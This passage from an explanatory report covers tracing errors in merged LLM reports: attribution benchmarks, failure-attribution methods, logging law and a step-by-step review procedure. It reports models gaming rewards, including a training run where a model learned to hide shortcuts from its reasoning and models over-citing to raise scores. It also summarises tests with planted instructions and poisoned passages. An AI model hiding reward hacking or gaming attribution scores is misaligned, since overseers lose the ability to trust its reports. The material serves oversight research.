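Suppose there are 200 passages and K is 5. The program starts with eight groups of 25 and never scores more than ten groups at once. If it estimates Shapley values from five random orders, it needs at most about 290 model calls over six rounds. Scoring all 200 passages individually in the same way would take about 1,000 calls.

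TracLLM also adjusts the scores in two ways. A passage may matter only when another passage is already in the prompt, so the program averages only the largest gains (the top 20%, for instance). It can also score the groups by several methods and keep the highest score. One method, *single-text*, gives the model one passage at a time and computes the probability of the original answer.

In a second test, the researchers added five false passages per question to a searchable database, and the model answered from the 50 passages that a search returned. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset from each test, showing the share of reported passages that were planted and the time taken per answer.

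| Method | Planted instructions | Time | Planted false passages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 s | 89% | 144 s |
| Single text | 94% | 4 s | 87% | 2 s |
| ContextCite | 72% | 411 s | 83% | 180 s |
| Shapley value, estimated | 68% | 456 s | 82% | 152 s |
| The model's own citations | 22% | 2 s | 74% | 1 s |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 s | 24% | 33 s |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy left four others in place. The single-text method did nearly as well as TracLLM, because any one copy was enough to produce the wrong answer, and it took about a hundredth of the time. The model's own citations were much better at identifying false passages than at identifying instructions, perhaps because only the false passages look like evidence for the answer.

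The single-text method fails when an answer needs two passages together. Wang, Zou and colleagues give the example of one text that states Bob's favourite phrase and another that tells the model to output it. Neither text alone would produce the phrase. The two half-right battery drafts have the same structure, and leave-one-out finds both. When several drafts each contain the whole claim, the single-text method finds them, but leave-one-out tends to miss them. Running both tests is worthwhile when there are only a handful of drafts.

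Testing each draft alone and removing each one in turn can still miss drafts that shaped the answer. Suppose drafts A and B together produce a claim, and so do C and D. No single draft is enough to produce the claim, and removing any one leaves a working pair. Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values finds every responsible text when all the texts in a set are necessary or when any one of them is enough, provided that K, the number of texts it returns, is at least the size of the set. Two alternative pairs fall outside this guarantee, though Shapley values computed over all sixteen combinations of the four drafts would give credit to each draft.

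An ordinary mistake that several drafts share is harder to find than one strong planted instruction. If an instruction raises the probability of a strange sentence from 0.001 to 0.95, removing it lowers the sentence's log-probability by about 6.9. If three drafts contain the same wrong date, removing one of them might lower the date's probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, which lowers its log-probability by about 0.02. The model may also tend to make this mistake without any drafts.

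A planted instruction is also easy to recognize once the trace points to it, because it doesn't belong in a research report. A wrong date is harder to recognize because it looks like any other date. All these tests also began with an answer that the researchers already knew was wrong, whereas a reviewer reading a merged report usually doesn't know which sentences to doubt.

### Finding the step that went wrong

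When a system of several agents fails, a developer wants to know which agent made the mistake and at what step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for testing methods that try to find both. Each failed run has a label for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than chance.

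These results are now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark's 184 failures came from agents running on GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). In October 2026, *DeFA* reported results on the same failures for a simple baseline in which a model goes through the log step by step. Across three models, the baseline found the exact step of the error in 22 to 27% of cases and the right agent in 41 to 47%. It came within three steps of the error in 59 to 61%, so a developer who read the suggested step and the three on either side would have found the mistake about three times in five.

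Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, because an agent can act many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still get the agent right. In a single merge where each agent writes one draft, agent accuracy and step accuracy are the same.

A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, gets its labels more directly. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. However, planted errors may differ from natural ones, as they did in the tests of silent correction. *DeFA* also notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer.

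*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), the year's most useful result for tracing, starts from the point that a map of who read what doesn't show where information went wrong. In its example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent then misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. A trace would correctly lead back to the program's output, which contains no error.

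Their method uses Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options and gives a probability for each. It has three stages:

1. For every step in the log, Jev estimates which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs.
2. The program selects up to two likely sources for each step, and Jev judges how the step used each of them.
3. Jev reads the whole run again, along with these judgments, and chooses the decisive error from all the steps.

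In the second stage, Jev chooses from nine labels. Three mean there is nothing to report, because the step used its source faithfully, didn't use it, or gave too little evidence to tell. Four mean that the step may have introduced an error by adopting something unverified, applying information where it didn't belong, misreading the source, or making a wrong correction. The last two mean that the step passed on an existing error or repaired one.

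In every group of the 1,228 failed runs from the two benchmarks, BLADE was the best or joint best of eight strategies at finding the exact step. It was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more accurate than asking the same model to read the whole log at once. The map of dependencies alone gave mixed results. Adding the judgments about how each step used its sources raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four groups where Guo and colleagues tested this separately. Shuffling the links and judgments among the steps lowered accuracy, so the gain did not come merely from adding more text to the prompt.

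The selective version usually did at least as well as checking every possible link. It did so in three of the groups while examining only 13 to 23% as many links. This suggests that a reviewer of merged drafts could find the few passages most likely to have shaped a sentence and read how the synthesizer used them.

The definition of a decisive error can be awkward to apply to a merge, because the label depends on what later steps would have done. In the battery example, draft A had the wrong number of batteries and draft B the wrong number of failures. If the synthesizer kept combining A's total with B's failures, correcting only draft A would change the answer from 2% to 1.6%, and correcting only draft B would change it to 1.25%, both still wrong. Choosing the other number from each draft would have given the right answer, so the decisive error seems to belong to the synthesizer, although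 both drafts were wrong. But if the synthesizer had received a fully correct draft A, it might have copied A's numbers, and then the decisive error would be A's.

### Assigning responsibility afterwards

An investigator who arrives months later needs a record made at the time. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and help its provider and the organizations that deploy it monitor how it works. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months.

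None of this applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't mention drafts. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Those logs must include at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a provider could argue that it is enough to log which models ran, when, and with what outcome, even though such a log might contain no text from the drafts. It is unclear whether regulators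 will accept this, so an organization that wants to trace merged answers should save the drafts and prompts regardless of the legal minimum. Six months may also be too short, since a complaint could take a year to arrive.

An investigator also needs a log of what each author read, because different runs can produce the same list of which drafts support which claims, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey. Without the log, the investigator can't tell whether an author copied a false figure from another draft or from a web page, which are different mistakes. If the log's owner could have edited it, the log is weak evidence in a dispute with that owner.

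A correct draft can lead to an error if the synthesizer misreads it, so influence doesn't establish fault. BLADE's labels separate misreadings from inherited errors, but they don't settle every question of blame. A synthesizer that copies a false figure has passed on an existing error, but it has also accepted the figure without verifying it. It has failed at its task if it was told to assess each draft critically, but not if it was told only to merge what the drafts state.

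### Whether traces support oversight

The general argument for using traces in oversight has four premises:

1. The reviewer can get the drafts.
2. The trace points to the drafts that influenced the statement.
3. The reviewer can judge whether those drafts are right and whether the answer represents them fairly.
4. The trace remains accurate when developers train or choose models partly for what their traces show.

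If all four are true, a trace lets a reviewer find errors that the final answer hides. Each of them can fail.

Some commercial services encrypt drafts, so reviewers can't always read them. This is the service's choice, not a technical limit. The company running the system has the text and could keep it, and a large customer could insist on access in its contract. A reviewer who can't get the drafts can still check the claim itself, but won't learn what else came from the same bad draft.

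The trace may also point to the wrong draft. Models attach citations to drafts they may not have used, and removing one of several matching drafts changes the answer little. An imperfect trace is still useful because the reviewer can test it. If changing a figure in the second draft changes the figure in the answer, the link is real. Testing a wrong lead wastes some time, but missing a link is more dangerous, because a reviewer may take a low score as proof that a draft is harmless and not read it. It is therefore safer to use a trace to decide what to read first than to decide what to skip.

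The best evidence on whether people can judge what a trace shows them comes from *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each chose three papers they had written and asked twelve questions about them. A system built on the open model Mixtral-8x7B answered with citations. In a two-hour session, or about ten minutes per answer, each expert first criticized the answers freely and then checked them against a list of possible errors.

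Without the checklist, only one of the ten experts noticed invented citation details, such as false authors, journals or page numbers, and that expert found them by chance after seeing mistakes in their own name. With the checklist, eight more found such details according to the paper's table, though its text names only five. The references were to the experts' own work, so a reviewer who doesn't know the papers would probably do worse.

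The experts were much better at judging content. All ten noticed unaided that the system had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed the main point. The study therefore suggests that experts can judge a draft on their own subject but are unlikely to check its references unless prompted. The checklist seems to have helped, but the experts always used it second, so some of the improvement may come from rereading the answers. Its questions were specific, and a trace can be specific in the same way by putting one sentence next to one passage. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not give the experts a trace, so whether one would have helped is untested.

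The remaining worry is that training could make traces less faithful to what the model did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (getting a good score without properly doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

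*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes two further details from the report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the same run. If these signs track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

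A synthesizer could come under similar pressure, although the run did not involve merging drafts. If a developer lowers the synthesizer's reward whenever it cites a draft that later turns out to be wrong, it could learn to avoid bad drafts, or to keep using them and cite a better one.

Logs and reruns are less exposed to this problem because they don't rely on the model's account of what it did. If a synthesizer hides its use of a draft, its answer will still change when someone alters that draft. But if a developer rewards a model for its ablation scores, the model may find other ways to raise them, as models did under SelfCite's reward when they began citing more text than they needed. The best protection is probably to keep any trace used for oversight out of training, and to compare the synthesizer's citations with reruns on a sample of its answers.

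### Checking one disputed sentence

Suppose a hospital receives a report on portable infusion pumps that a language model merged from four drafts, and a nurse doubts the sentence "The pump runs for 40 hours on battery." A reviewer has the saved prompt and can rerun the merge, but can't see the model's probabilities.

| Step | What to do | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look for a reliable source that settles the claim directly | None |
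| 2 | Search the drafts for the disputed detail, and compare the wording of the draft and the answer in both directions | None |
| 3 | Run the merge ten times with all the drafts and ten times with none | 20 |
| 4 | Remove every draft that makes the claim, and run the merge ten times | 10 |
| 5 | Put those drafts back, change the disputed detail everywhere it appears, and run the merge ten times | 10 |
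| 6 | Read the log to find out what the authors of those drafts had read | None |
| 7 | Check the claim against the original source | None |

Here the reviewer doesn't have the manufacturer's manual, so they go on to the second step. Drafts B and D both give 40 hours, draft A gives 14, and draft C doesn't mention the battery. The reviewer then reruns the merge ten times with all the drafts and ten times without them. Nine of the ten answers with the drafts give 40 hours, and none of the ten without them do. When the reviewer removes B and D together, no answer gives 40 and most give 14. When the reviewer changes 40 to 44 in both drafts, nine of the ten answers give 44.

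The reviewer now knows that the figure came from B or D, but not which one the synthesizer used. The log shows that D's author had read B, and that B's author had read page 31 of the manual. The reviewer checks that page and finds that it gives 14 hours. The error began in B, so the reviewer corrects both drafts, runs the merge again, and checks the other facts that B took from the manual.

The whole procedure takes about 40 model calls. Ten runs of each prompt are enough to reveal large effects like these, but not small ones.

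If the search in the second step finds no draft with the claim, the synthesizer may have combined several drafts or made the claim up. The reviewer can then rerun the merge with each draft left out in turn, and with each draft alone. Four drafts require eight more prompts, or 80 calls at ten runs each.

This takes much less computation if the model's probabilities are available. Scoring the disputed sentence under every combination of four drafts takes sixteen passes, including those with no drafts, with each draft missing, with each draft alone and with every matching group removed. Two more passes, with the figure changed in the drafts, give the probabilities of the old sentence and the altered one.

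In several situations, the reviewer should stop tracing and verify the claim directly:

- A reliable source is easy to reach and the reviewer only needs to know whether the sentence is true. The manual would have settled the pump question with no model calls.
- The drafts are missing, or the record doesn't contain the prompt that the synthesizer received.
- The claim appears about as often without the drafts as with them. The model would probably have made it anyway, so finding a matching draft won't explain much.
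- Removing the matching drafts and changing their figures both have little effect. Further tests might eventually find the cause, but they could easily take longer than checking the claim.
- Several drafts agree and the log leads all of them back to one source. More reruns can't show whether that source is right.

If someone might act on the sentence before the trace is finished, the reviewer should take it out of the report before tracing it. If no reliable source can confirm the sentence, it should stay out or carry a clear warning, however many drafts contain it.
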